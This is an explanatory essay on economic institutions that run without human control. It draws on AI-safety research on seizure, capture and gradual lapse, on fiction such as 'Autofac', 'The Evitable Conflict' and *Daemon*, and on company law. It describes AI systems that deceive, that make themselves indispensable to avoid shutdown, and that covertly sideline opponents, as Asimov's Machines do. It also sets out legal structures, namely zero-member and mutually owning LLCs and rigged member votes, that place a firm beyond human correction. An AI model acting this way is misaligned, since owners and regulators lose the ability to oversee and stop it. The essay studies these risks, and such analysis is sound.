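# Economic institutions that run without human control: the scenarios of fiction and of policy analysis

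## What does it mean to lose control of an economic institution?

An autonomous institution is a firm, factory, fund or market in which software makes the operating decisions without human direction. Novelists have described economies of such institutions since the 1950s, and since about 2014 lawyers, economists and AI researchers have studied them as a practical possibility. They ask who would decide what such an economy makes, who would own it and earn from it, and whether governments could still intervene, and the answers depend on what counts as human control.

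### A firm that hands over its decisions

A hypothetical firm with one owner and nine staff imports kitchenware and sells it online. In the first year the owner installs a program that reorders stock whenever it drops below a level she has chosen. In the second year she lets the program pick suppliers and quantities within a monthly budget. In the third year it takes over prices, at first within ten per cent of her own figures. She approves every request to go outside that range, so eventually she removes the limit. In the fourth year software starts to rank job applicants and send offers, and the employee who knew the suppliers by name retires without a successor. The owner now reads a monthly summary, and profits are up.

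It is hard to say at which step she lost control. Removing the price band took away a limit, and the hiring decision, which came last, concerned people, but she could have undone either the next morning. Undoing them became harder over the four years, though she never decided that it should. Nobody on the staff can now negotiate with a supplier, today's prices depend on purchases the program made months ago, and her competitors run similar software.

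*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over society without any sudden takeover. It gives hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers as examples of ordinary decisions that businesses may increasingly pass to AI.

### Automation, delegation and autonomy

The first-year reordering program is automation, because a machine carries out a task that a person has fully specified. Choosing suppliers within a budget is delegation, because the machine decides within limits that a person sets. Pricing became autonomous once the price band was gone, because after that nobody set or reviewed its limits.

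Engineers have long graded human control over machines by degrees. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. The newest scales cover AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, code and payments. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts them by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs permission, and an observer only watches.

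Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice, separate from its ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask for approval before each action, while a program that can only use a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day unsupervised. The kitchenware firm could therefore become autonomous with fairly simple software.

Their definition of a user also creates a problem for firms, because the user may be another AI agent. Suppose the purchasing agent needs approval from the pricing agent, and the pricing agent needs approval from an agent that manages cash. The purchasing and pricing agents then each have an approver, but neither approver is a person. A scale that grades one agent and its user therefore cannot show whether people control the institution.

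### Four tests of control

People control an institution when they can set its aims, understand what it does, overrule its individual decisions, and shut it down without unacceptable harm.

Similar lists appear in guidance for single AI systems. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes controllability as the ability to direct, oversee, intervene in and override what a system does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes legibility, interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles for managing AI agents.

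*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control by results. People are in control if they can set attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and reset them, even if they don't control the AI system itself. The kitchenware owner wants profit and may get it for years. But if she then decides to buy only from suppliers with decent working conditions, and nobody in the firm knows how to make the software comply, she is no longer in control by this definition either.

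Control also depends on timing. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" only for what people do beforehand or in real time, and distinguish it from oversight. By this definition, a monthly summary does not give the owner control, because it reports purchases already made.

The table applies the tests to the firm in its fourth year and to three familiar devices. An index fund holds the shares on a published list, in proportions set by the list's rules. The trading program buys and sells shares within fractions of a second.

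| | Set the aims? | Understand the conduct? | Overrule a decision? | Shut down at a bearable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, with a dial | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes, in most buildings |
| Index fund | Yes, though the list's publisher writes the rules | Yes, the rules are public | The fund's managers can; a small investor can only sell | Yes, the fund sells its shares and repays investors |
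| Trading program | Yes | Partly, and mostly afterwards | Rarely before the trade is complete | Usually, for a single program |
| Kitchenware firm | In principle | Partly, from summaries | Yes, one at a time | Only with months of disruption |

The trading program and the kitchenware firm fail different tests of control. The program's owners can switch it off and wait, but no one can read its order before the exchange fills it. The kitchenware owner has time to cancel any single purchase or job offer, but she cannot easily manage without the system that produces them. The index fund passes almost every test, even though no person picks its shares, because its rules are short, public and stable. The amount of human work left in an institution is therefore a poor guide to how much control people have over it.

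The ability to shut an institution down is the hardest to judge from outside, because a working off switch is little evidence of control. *Human Control* (2023) shows mathematically that an agent can obey every shutdown instruction and still avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that no sensible person would give the instruction. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect whole economies to become dependent on AI in the same way, and they compare AI infrastructure to a power grid, which a country can't switch off without immense harm.

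The potential harm also depends on where a system is used. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three features of the setting that affect the danger: how critical the surrounding processes are, what resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, switching off a thermostat does no harm in a spare bedroom but could ruin the stock in a vaccine store.

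### How owners control a firm today

Owners had trouble controlling firms long before software existed. A firm is an organisation that combines workers, equipment and materials to produce something for sale. Most large firms are companies, which the law treats as persons that can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Each shareholder owns part of the company, and a share usually carries a vote and a claim on the profits. The shareholders elect directors, who appoint the senior managers and take the largest decisions. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but the company's creditors cannot pursue their homes or savings. People can therefore own parts of many companies without watching any of them closely.

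Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes a corporation as a group of people who work together under a set of rules. In a passage quoted in io9's *How Much Longer Before Companies Start To Run Themselves?*, he adds that a company's mission exists only as far as its directors and shareholders interpret it. These people can also change their minds about the mission. Buterin then asks what would happen if the mission were written in code instead. This is the idea behind decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which keep their rules and funds in programs on a blockchain.

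The people who run a company are seldom the people who own it. This creates what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who has separate interests and knows more about the work. A manager may want a larger company while the shareholders want a more profitable one, and the shareholders see little beyond the accounts. Shareholders respond by tying the manager's pay to profits, hiring outside auditors, electing directors who can dismiss the manager, and relying on legal duties that carry personal penalties. If these measures fail, they can sell their shares.

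Most of these remedies work on someone who wants money, a career and a clean record. An AI agent can do a manager's job without wanting any of them. The talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* presents this as an advantage because AI-run companies might operate much faster than human ones, and AI workers would be easier to manage since they need no human-style pay or motivation. But an owner cannot discipline a program by threatening to cut its pay. She can instead test it on invented cases before giving it the job, log every message it sends, and rewrite its instructions overnight. These powers are stronger than any a shareholder has over a chief executive, provided that someone in the firm still has the time and knowledge to use them.

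### Seizure, capture and lapse

People could lose control of an institution because an AI system seizes it, because a few people use machines to capture it, or because control lapses as many separate decisions to delegate add up.

AI safety researchers have given the most attention to seizure, in which an AI system acquires aims that its makers did not intend, hides them, and resists correction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of the traits such a system would need, including strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. It rates loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the more capable models of 2026.

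In a capture, the machines follow instructions. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control. Within a company, a founder might use software that follows orders to replace employees who could refuse them. The founder would pass all four tests, but the other shareholders, the staff and perhaps the regulator would fail them.

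Control can lapse without a malfunction or anyone intending harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this passive loss of control and describes two ways it can happen. Decisions may become too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or people may stop checking because they trust the system and nobody requires them to check. The report draws on research into automation bias, which has found many cases of people relying complacently on automated recommendations. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the process in an economy as a series of small, apparently sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money. The kitchenware firm is an example of a lapse, as are most of the economic scenarios, including blogger Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" and AI researcher Andrew Critch's "production web".

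Evidence about seizure is little help in estimating how likely a lapse is. Uuk and colleagues leave passive loss out of their review, and the kitchenware software would pass a laboratory test for deception. Kulveit and colleagues argue that better-behaved AI would not be enough to prevent a lapse, because aligning each system with its designers' intentions does not keep the wider economy responsive to people. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

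Researchers disagree about whether delegation alone amounts to a loss of control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose scheme Uuk and colleagues summarise, holds that it does once a system acts on its own view of what people would approve instead of waiting for commands. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, answer that people can delegate widely and still keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Everyday business supports the second view. A shop owner who leaves her taxes to an accountant has not lost control of the shop, because she can find another accountant. Yampolskiy's worry applies if there is no other accountant and she has forgotten how to read the books.

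### A matter of degree

Nobody has full control of today's economy. The holder of a hundred shares in a large company cannot set its aims or overrule its managers, and no person decides the world price of wheat. Some critics conclude that it makes no sense to talk of losing control, because people never had it. Others, including Watson and Brezovec, argue that people cannot command a social system from outside and can at most disturb it. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping a system's constraints and incentives is an imperfect form of control, and that without the concept of control, we could not distinguish a government that can steer an economy from one that cannot. They also insist on asking who is in control and at what level. For example, a board may direct its company firmly while the town that depends on the company's factory has no say.

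The reply is persuasive because people do have some control over the economy now. Kulveit and colleagues list strikes, boycotts and the choice of employer among the ways people deliberately steer it. They also note that even the cruellest states and economies of the past relied on human work, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Nobody has to organise this check, but it would not constrain an institution that runs without people.

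Sienicki and Sienicki express the general worry as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). The first term is the capacity of AI systems to do consequential things at time t, and the second is the capacity of people and institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens even if nobody gives up any power. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, and they warn that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety. The formula still describes the kitchenware owner's situation, since she knows as much about her trade as she did four years ago but the software now makes far more of the decisions.

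How much a loss of control matters depends largely on whether people can reverse it. Stix and colleagues, whose classification Uuk and colleagues also summarise, grade losses by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. A batch of wrongly ordered saucepans scores low on both, while a week of mispricing at every online shop would be severe but brief. The gravest cases score high on both. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that reaching them takes several steps, each of which needs its own evidence: people transfer authority, their influence erodes, and then they lose any realistic means of regaining it.

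Those means cost money to keep. The kitchenware owner could have replaced the retiring buyer and let the new one place a tenth of the orders by hand, so that someone in the firm still knew how. But she would have paid a salary every year for a skill she might never need, and a competitor without that expense could have undercut her prices.

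## What have novelists imagined when production runs itself?

Novelists have been more interested in economies where nobody can buy back lost skills, as the kitchenware owner still could have. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Automation* traces the idea of a self-sustaining system of machines to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872). It describes how writers lost the earlier hope that automatic production would free people from labour, and came to fear that machines would use up the world's resources, that people would grow machine-like by relying on them, or that a breakdown would leave everyone helpless. The imagery became grimmer in the 1950s, as in Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), which depicts a hopeless revolt against automation.

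Four works deal closely with how a self-running economy might escape correction, and each gives a different reason.

### "Autofac": an order nobody can cancel

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), which Fandom's *Autofac (short story)* reproduces, takes place after a nuclear war. Early in the war, a planet-wide network of automatic factories took over the supply of food and goods. The Institute of Applied Cybernetics had complete control of the network, but the fighting destroyed the knowledge of how to send it instructions. Five years after the network began its task, driverless trucks still bring food, clothing and medical supplies to the settlements, but the factories have used up half a dozen basic minerals. Each factory may work only in its own area, but the network as a whole has no limits, and it has first claim on raw materials.

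The network takes orders from the settlements, samples local conditions and registers whether a delivery has arrived, so the survivors look for a message that it will act on. Three men wait for a truck and smash everything it unloads, and the truck drops an identical load. They put the cartons back on board, and it tips them out again. Then they drink some of the milk, spit it out and curse, and the truck gives them a complaint form with boxes for defects such as sourness or contamination. O'Neill, who knows the network best, reasons that the factory would test for any listed defect, find nothing and ignore the complaint. They write in the space for further remarks that the milk is "pizzled", a word he has just made up. The factory has no test for that, so it sends a machine that can talk.

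The machine reports that the milk meets every standard. O'Neill defines "pizzled" as the condition of a product that nobody needs, and the machine replies that people do need milk and have no other source. When he finally tells it that the war is over and asks the network to shut down, it cites a rule that the factories will stop only when their production "merely duplicates outside production". Their sampling has found no outside production, so they continue.

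The rule makes sense in wartime, when stopping too early would starve people. But the survivors cannot start making milk without machines and raw materials, and the network has both. The network's own operation therefore prevents the condition for handing production back from being met. An expiry date or a second body with the power to cancel the order would have avoided this. The complaint channel is no substitute, because its designers meant it for faults in the milk, and the machine that answers can collect facts but cannot change the rule.

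O'Neill then gives up on messages and tries incentives. Machines from different factories normally ignore one another, because each factory has its own territory. But some territories overlap, and raw materials are running out. The settlers learn from their unfilled orders that Detroit and Pittsburgh are both short of tungsten. They strip the metal from cutting tools, surgical instruments and magnets in all the settlements, and pile it at a point equally far from both factories. Pittsburgh's machines arrive first and start hauling it away. Detroit's machines attack them, both factories send weapons, and soon each is gathering allies. The settlements receive a notice that all shipments have stopped.

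Chin and colleagues count shaping a system's incentives as an imperfect form of control. The tungsten plan is a good example, because the settlers can start a war between factories but cannot limit it or choose what survives.

More than a year later, O'Neill and the other settlers wear coarse home-made clothes and travel by horse-drawn cart, but they still trade with other settlements. Before the war between the factories, O'Neill had flown over people living beyond the network's reach, gaunt and ragged among the ruins of their town. His own settlement is now much closer to that condition, and he is no longer sure this was what he wanted. When a missile from San Francisco wrecks the Kansas City factory, he and his companion Morrison climb down into it to look for machines they can use. They find one sealed level still working. It is firing capsules into the air, each holding microscopic machinery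 that begins to build a miniature copy of the factory.

The writer Tom Disch called "Autofac" one of the earliest ecological warnings in science fiction. Dick wrote in 1976 that he had instead been thinking that factories, if they became fully automated, might begin to show the survival instinct of living things and perhaps arrive at similar solutions. The capsules are seeds in this sense, but the plot doesn't need an instinct to explain them. The factories have orders to keep supplying people and can repair themselves, so making copies is another way for a factory under bombardment to carry out its orders.

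A roboticist's review, Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Autofac (short story, streaming episode)*, objects that Dick has combined two contradictory technologies. His factories cannot detect that a smaller population no longer needs their output, yet they can redesign themselves against every attack. The reviewer finds the failure to detect falling demand plausible and compares it to Saginaw Vanguard, a parts factory that General Motors opened in 1982 and that relied mainly on robots. The factory won awards and ran very well, but the company closed it in 1992 because too few people were buying GM cars.

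The objection is only partly right about the story. The settlers do need the deliveries, as their later poverty shows, and the network has failed to fill some of their orders. They complain that it consumes everything and will not hand production back. A system can also be inventive about means and rigid about ends without contradiction. A chess program can find moves that astonish its programmers, but it will still play to win when its opponent is a child. It is harder to believe that the network could invent self-building seeds when its spokesman describes itself as incapable of conceptual thought. Unlike O'Neill, GM's managers at Saginaw could close the plant.

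"Autofac" can also be read as a story about what sociologists call reification, which is treating an institution people made as if it were a fact of nature. Human engineers set the rule that keeps the factories running, and the talking machine introduces itself in the recorded voice of an Institute technician, now dead. O'Neill and Morrison still sometimes blame the Institute, but the survivors mostly treat the network as an alien enemy. One of them says "It's the network or us" while attacking the machine.

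This reading explains why they are furious better than it explains why they lose. A school timetable or a tax code changes if enough people with authority agree to change it, even if it feels like a fact of nature. Everyone in O'Neill's living room agrees that the factories should stop, but the factories no longer need anybody's cooperation, so the institution has become as independent of its makers as they imagine it to be.

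### "The Waging of the Peace": factories that adapt to attack

Frederik Pohl's "The Waging of the Peace" (1959) depicts a glut rather than the shortages of Dick's story. Jack Tighe, once the mayor of a small town, has become president of the United States after a nuclear war and has outlawed advertising. The review *Galaxy Magazine, August 1959* explains that people then buy only what they need, and demand falls almost to nothing. But the automated factories keep producing. Pohl had already written a comedy about overabundance, "The Midas Plague" (1954).

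A car dealer named Bill Cossett asks Tighe to relax the ban but is instead drafted into the siege of the fortified National Electro-Mech plant, which, according to Worlds Without End's *GMRC Review*, has been inundating him with new Buicks. The factories are underground and almost invulnerable. Their trucks are so heavily defended that the army spends scarce ammunition destroying new consumer goods. The factories also adapt to each kind of attack, which makes the next one harder.

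Cossett and his colleagues eventually get inside the factory by disguising themselves as raw materials, and they cut off its supplies. They are celebrating with a picnic near the exit when another truck emerges. Its crates contain shiny, floating objects made of pure force fields, which the factory can produce without any materials.

Dick's survivors have no working government and cannot get a message to anyone with authority. Pohl's Tighe has a government and an army, and his trouble begins when a law banning advertising succeeds in removing demand for the factories' goods. Nothing makes the factories cut output when sales fall. In an ordinary firm, unsold stock uses up cash until the owner cuts production or goes bankrupt. Pohl's factories evidently face no such limit, so they respond to attacks on their trucks but not to the absence of buyers. The roboticist's complaint about Dick therefore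 fits Pohl's factories better, though some implausibility is acceptable in a satire of consumer society.

In "Autofac," the shortage of tungsten gives people the only leverage they have. Pohl's characters also cut off the factory's raw materials, but this works only until the factory substitutes force fields. The force fields are a joke, but real manufacturers also respond to shortages by changing materials, so withholding an input controls a producer only while it has no substitute.

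### "The Evitable Conflict": a system too benevolent to correct

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052, when each of the world's four regions has a Machine, a supercomputer that directs its economy. Nothing is overproduced, and Deseret News (2026), in an article on the story, credits the Machines with ending shortages, famine and unemployment. Then small things go wrong, and LitCharts' guide to *I, Robot* lists a canal in Mexico that is two months behind schedule, a shortfall at the Almaden mercury mines and layoffs at a hydroponics plant.

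Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, looks for the cause by elimination. One expert assures him that the Machines cannot malfunction. Another explains that nobody can feed them false data, because they reject any figure that conflicts with the rest of their data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. Some knowledge cannot be entered at all. Experienced cotton buyers, for example, grade a bale by feeling a tuft and cannot explain how they do it. But that would not account for the errors. Byerley concludes that managers must be ignoring the Machines' advice. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a movement of powerful industrialists who resent taking orders from a computer, and plans to outlaw it.

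Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, explains that disobedience makes no difference, because every departure from a Machine's advice becomes data for its next calculation. If a manager always produces a tenth more steel than the Machine advises, and 110,000 tonnes are needed, the Machine will advise 100,000. The manager overrules it and delivers the 110,000 tonnes, so he keeps the formal right to decide but no longer affects the result.

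The same knowledge of people's habits lets a Machine arrange for someone to fail, and Calvin believes the errors are deliberate. The First Law of Asimov's robots forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. She reasons that for Machines that work for everybody, the law must protect humanity as a whole. In her view, the Machines must protect themselves because their destruction would harm humanity by disrupting the economy more than anything else could. They do so by gently removing their opponents from positions of influence. The company that runs the Almaden mines has to sell them, the engineer in charge of the canal loses the project, and the head of the hydroponics plant loses his factory but finds another job. The Machines keep this secret because the truth would make people unhappy. When Byerley asks one of them about the errors, it answers that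 the matter "admits of no explanation".

People have thus lost their say because the system is benevolent, so giving it better intentions would not solve the problem. Unlike a computer built only to answer questions, the Machines have grounds for resisting their removal, because their duty to prevent harm extends to the harm that would follow if people switched them off.

Byerley is horrified. In LitCharts' summary, Calvin replies that people have always been subject to social and economic forces they didn't understand. The Machines understand those forces and look after people, so perhaps nothing of value has been lost.

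Her case has some strength. The Machines have made war and famine avoidable, and the people they push aside suffer little worse than a change of job. Byerley's remedy, banning a political movement and making all managers swear they did not belong to it, would have been harsher. If a say in running the economy matters only because it tends to produce good decisions, people have given up very little.

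Calvin compares the Machines with forces such as the weather and the economy, but those forces do not resist correction. Farmers who dig a reservoir suffer less in the next drought, and they do not lose their farms for having dug it. Governments have learned something about bank failures and have made some of them rarer. People never controlled these forces, but they could improve their position by learning and organising. The Machines detect organised opposition and dissolve it, so people can no longer improve their position that way.

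People also no longer choose where their society is going. Calvin admits she does not know what the Machines consider best for humanity. It might be a farming society with fewer people, complete urbanisation or a rigid caste system, and they would move towards it without telling anyone. Someone happy to let an expert set steel output could still object to an expert choosing a caste system.

Even a person who cares only about results has reason to worry, because nobody can check them. Calvin calls her account a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. A canal that a Machine delays deliberately looks the same as one that is late because of a fault, and a Machine that had begun to pursue some other purpose could refuse to explain itself in the same words. Even if Calvin is right about everything the Machines have done so far, people have lost the means of finding out when she stops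 being right.

### *Daemon*: a dead founder's program

Asimov's Machines rely on managers to carry out their advice. The program in Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006) also depends on people, and gets their help by paying and threatening them. In the novel, Matthew Sobol, a celebrated designer of online games, dies of brain cancer. Software he left running finds his obituary on the internet, which sets off other programs. According to a summary of a talk by Suarez, these programs move money, recruit people and kill.

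The software needs little intelligence to do any of this. Security Boulevard (2014) explains that Sobol drew up a tree of possible outcomes before his death and set the Daemon to watch for them. He wanted to force a revolution and was willing to destroy the old order to do it. The program monitors news headlines, according to Apple Books' *Daemon*, so a reported event can set off a step that Sobol had prepared. The recruits do the physical work that the program can't do and provide much of the judgement it lacks.

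Sobol has captured institutions with machines that follow his orders, and his death protects the scheme. The police cannot arrest him, bargain with him or change his mind, and he can no longer reveal his secrets. Many of the people who might be able to stop the Daemon earn money and status by serving it.

Sobol supplied the Daemon's first tasks, but members who gained power began to issue their own and to add branches to the tree. A commentary from the P2P Foundation notes that by the time there were millions of members, the Daemon was no longer the system Sobol had envisioned. The commentary attributes its growth to the labour of individual people within a reputation system that rewards members for improving the network and kills anyone who tries to wreck it.

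In the sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), the Daemon is firmly in control from the opening chapters, and its members tear civilisation apart and rebuild it, according to the publisher, Penguin Random House (2010). Supporters found communities called holons, which try to be self-sufficient and use natural sources of energy. According to TV Tropes, the network's main work shifts from destroying threats to running an economy that its members create. Sobol had designed the network to adapt to its members' wishes, and when an operative called Loki abuses his position, an avatar that members have created strips him of his powers. Members can therefore restrain the powerful, which O'Neill and Byerley never can.

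The story also ends with something like consent. Hibbert (2012), in *Daemon & Freedom*, reports that the creator finally offers to give up the Daemon's power, and that a representative of the people under its protection says it should continue. By then, government agents have been ruthless in trying to defeat the Daemon, so the alternative looks frightening. The Daemon has also taken power through violence and hacking, and it kills saboteurs. Approval under those conditions is weak evidence that people would have chosen the Daemon freely, and people outside the network have no say in the decision.

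A mass refusal to work would threaten Suarez's Daemon more than any other system in these stories. Dick's and Pohl's factories employ nobody, and Asimov's Machines allow for disobedience in advance. Kulveit and colleagues count strikes among the ways people steer an economy, and Suarez describes how a program could weaken that power without replacing any workers, just by rewarding those who cooperate and making the others afraid to refuse.

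### The four works and the tests of control

The table shows the results of the four tests for each system as it is during most of the story. For *Daemon*, the results depend on whether a person belongs to the network.

| | Set the aims? | Understand the conduct? | Overrule a decision? | Shut down at a bearable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Autofac" | Not since the war | Largely, though the seeds come as a surprise | No, the truck replaces whatever people destroy | No, the settlements lose their supplies and the factory copies itself |
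| "The Waging of the Peace" | No, the law changes demand but not output | Partly, since the factories keep adapting | Only by destroying the goods | No, the factory learns to do without materials |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | No, the Machines judge what is good for humanity | Only by guesswork | In form, but the next advice allows for it | No, the economy depends on the Machines and they weaken anyone who might try |
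| *Daemon* and *Freedom™* | Sobol at first, later the members in part | Members in part, outsiders very little | Members sometimes, outsiders no | Governments try and fail |

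## Can a company legally run with nobody in charge?

Suarez's Daemon has to pay and threaten people partly because it has no legal standing. A character in a Charles Stross story avoids this problem by registering companies.

### "Troubadour": sixteen thousand companies without managers

In *Troubadour*, a chapter of the novel *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), an inventor named Manfred Macx has created a grid of more than sixteen thousand companies. Each company has three directors, which are also companies, and is itself a director of three others. Each runs a script and receives instructions from its directors, including orders to pass on to the companies it directs. Central software files the accounts and votes in new directors. Macx wants the grid to allocate resources as a central planning agency would, but without planners.

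A lawyer working for Macx's wife calls Macx to ask whether he is a director of one of these companies. Macx looks it up and finds that he is only a technical contractor. The company's president, secretary and chair are other companies, which own all its shares.

Lawsuits then hit half the companies within 22 hours and keep arriving at a rate of one every sixteen seconds. Some allege wrongful dismissal by companies that have no employees. Macx concludes that somebody has automated lawsuits just as he automated companies, and he expects them to saturate every court in the United States if they continue for a week. Meanwhile, his wife's lawyer has a court order freezing his assets, which the lawyer says include the companies.

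Software can form a company or file a claim in moments, but a judge still has to read the papers. A company without people needs a way to answer lawsuits, because a defendant who doesn't respond usually loses by default. The freezing order is a separate threat because the court looked beyond the companies' paperwork to the man who set them up.

### The zero-member LLC

Corporation statutes in the United States normally require human directors, so Macx's grid would need a different legal form there. The limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible. Its owners, called members, govern it through an operating agreement, a private contract that they generally don't have to file with the state.

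In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, explains how software could run such a company by itself. Bayern starts from Bitcoin, a digital currency that lets a program receive and spend money without a bank account in anyone's name. A program could, for example, operate a network of vending machines by paying people to install and refill them and checking that they had done it. But it could not own the machines or sign a lease, because a program is legally property.

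Suppose the kitchenware owner wants to retire and leave her software running. She registers an LLC with herself as its only member. Its operating agreement commits it to do whatever the software determines, within any terms she writes in. She transfers the stock, the computers and the rights to the software to the LLC. Then she withdraws, leaving a zero-member LLC, which has no owners and is governed internally by the operating agreement alone.

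An LLC is already a legal person, like any other company, and the operating agreement makes the program's outputs the LLC's decisions, so nobody has to persuade a court that software is a person. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, though it would need some way to hire a lawyer if somebody sued. The owner could put a lawyer on retainer before she left.

Nobody would own the profits. The software might reinvest them or lower its prices, and Bayern compares such a business to a non-profit organisation that needs very little supervision. The agreement could also name people who would receive money, as shareholders do, but have no vote and so could never replace the management.

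### The rule about companies without members

The owner's withdrawal is the disputed step. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. The rule allows for ordinary gaps, such as the weeks between a parent's death and the children's decision to take over a family company.

Bayern argues that a founder can opt out of the 90-day limit. The act lists the provisions that an operating agreement may not change. The list includes members' right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud or oppression, but it doesn't include the limit. Bayern concedes that the omission may be an oversight. Other statutes are at least as permissive. Bayern, Burri and colleagues point out in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that New York's default period is 180 days and that the operating agreement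 can set a different one. Virginia has no default limit.

German lawyers have debated the memberless company since 1915. According to Bayern and colleagues, most now hold that it can exist only for a transitional period before it is dissolved. One traditional objection is that a company without members has nobody to make its decisions. That objection is weaker if software can make them.

In the United States, a founder needs only one state that allows LLCs with no members. Courts judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed, so if a zero-member LLC were valid in Virginia, it could also do business in Ohio.

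### Companies that own each other

A founder who distrusts the memberless version can use two companies instead. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) describes a founder who forms two LLCs, binds both to the software, makes each the only member of the other, and then withdraws from both. The two companies own each other, as the companies in Macx's larger grid do, so each has a member and the 90-day period never starts.

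A company can also have human members who are powerless to change what it does, so a register that lists human owners doesn't prove that people can control it. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, and the founder pays 20 of them to vote against everything. Even if the other 980 all voted for a change, it would fall ten votes short.

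### Would a court allow it?

Matt Scherer, a critic of the method, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue without members. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so he thinks a company with no members is no longer an LLC. He also takes the statute's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that legislators expected humans to be in ultimate control. Above all, he thinks judges would find the result absurd.

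Bayern answers that the New York definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute provides for periods without members. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, regardless of the pronouns in the statute. Even if an LLC were dissolved, it could still hold property and go to court while somebody wound up its affairs, which sometimes takes years.

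On whether such a company would be absurd, he asks how the question would reach a judge. In his example, a robot uses its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company that owns it. They would struggle to show that anyone had wronged them, and it is unclear who should get the house if a court dissolved the company. Lawyers also once found single-member companies strange, but these are now routine.

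Bayern has the stronger argument about wording. His prediction about judges is less secure, because it assumes a sympathetic defendant, a robot that pays for its house and bothers nobody. If the first zero-member LLC to reach a court had taken pensioners' savings, the need to protect the victims would give the judge a good reason to prefer Scherer's reading.

### LoPucki's case against algorithmic entities

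In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, defines algorithmic entities as legal entities controlled by software, with no human in control. He doubts that American statutes let an LLC remain without members but accepts that a pair of LLCs would satisfy them. He thinks governments should prevent algorithmic entities and explains why company law makes that very hard.

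Closing the LLC route would achieve little, because software can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. To test this, LoPucki formed a Delaware corporation whose charter abolished its board and put an LLC in charge. The state accepted the filing, but that does not mean a court would uphold the charter. If one state threatens a ban, a company can also register in another without relocating its business.

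To enforce a ban, a government would then have to find the companies it covered. LoPucki noted that most American states did not ask who owned or controlled the companies they registered, and he thought a bill in Congress to require disclosure was unlikely to pass. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting, which reopened much of the gap in ownership information.

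The remaining reason is that governments compete for the money that company registrations bring in. Fees and taxes from companies made up 27 per cent of Delaware's budget in 2004. A state that questioned companies more closely would lose registrations to less demanding states.

LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime. A legitimate business run by software has to beat its human rivals on price or quality, but in crime it has the added advantage that only its human rivals risk prison. He cites one commentator's suggestion of an automated brokerage for assassins, which could launder its fees through layers of companies. A program can already demand a ransom in bitcoin without owning a company, but it needs an identity to rent an office, open a bank account or sue a customer. A company provides one without the forgery that a false human identity requires.

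This explains where algorithmic entities would have an advantage, but not how many there would be, since someone has to launch each one and give up control of it. LoPucki lists possible motives, including terrorism, philanthropy, curiosity and the wish to avoid liability. A founder who gave software only a general goal, such as maximising returns, might escape conviction because prosecutors could not prove that he intended a particular crime. Bayern is less pessimistic, because an LLC protects its members from the company's debts but doesn't excuse anyone's own negligence. A designer who released a dangerous system would probably still be liable.

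### What software gains from a legal shell

Bayern's more general reply to the alarm is that software can already do almost everything an algorithmic entity could do, as long as one willing person owns a company and lets the software run it. On this view, removing that person adds little danger. LoPucki sets out this argument before answering it.

LoPucki argues that an entity without a human helper would be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy than one with a helper. Ruthlessness is the weakest of these points. Most people would refuse to do some of the things a program might do, but they can only object to what they know about, and an owner who leaves everything to software may never check.

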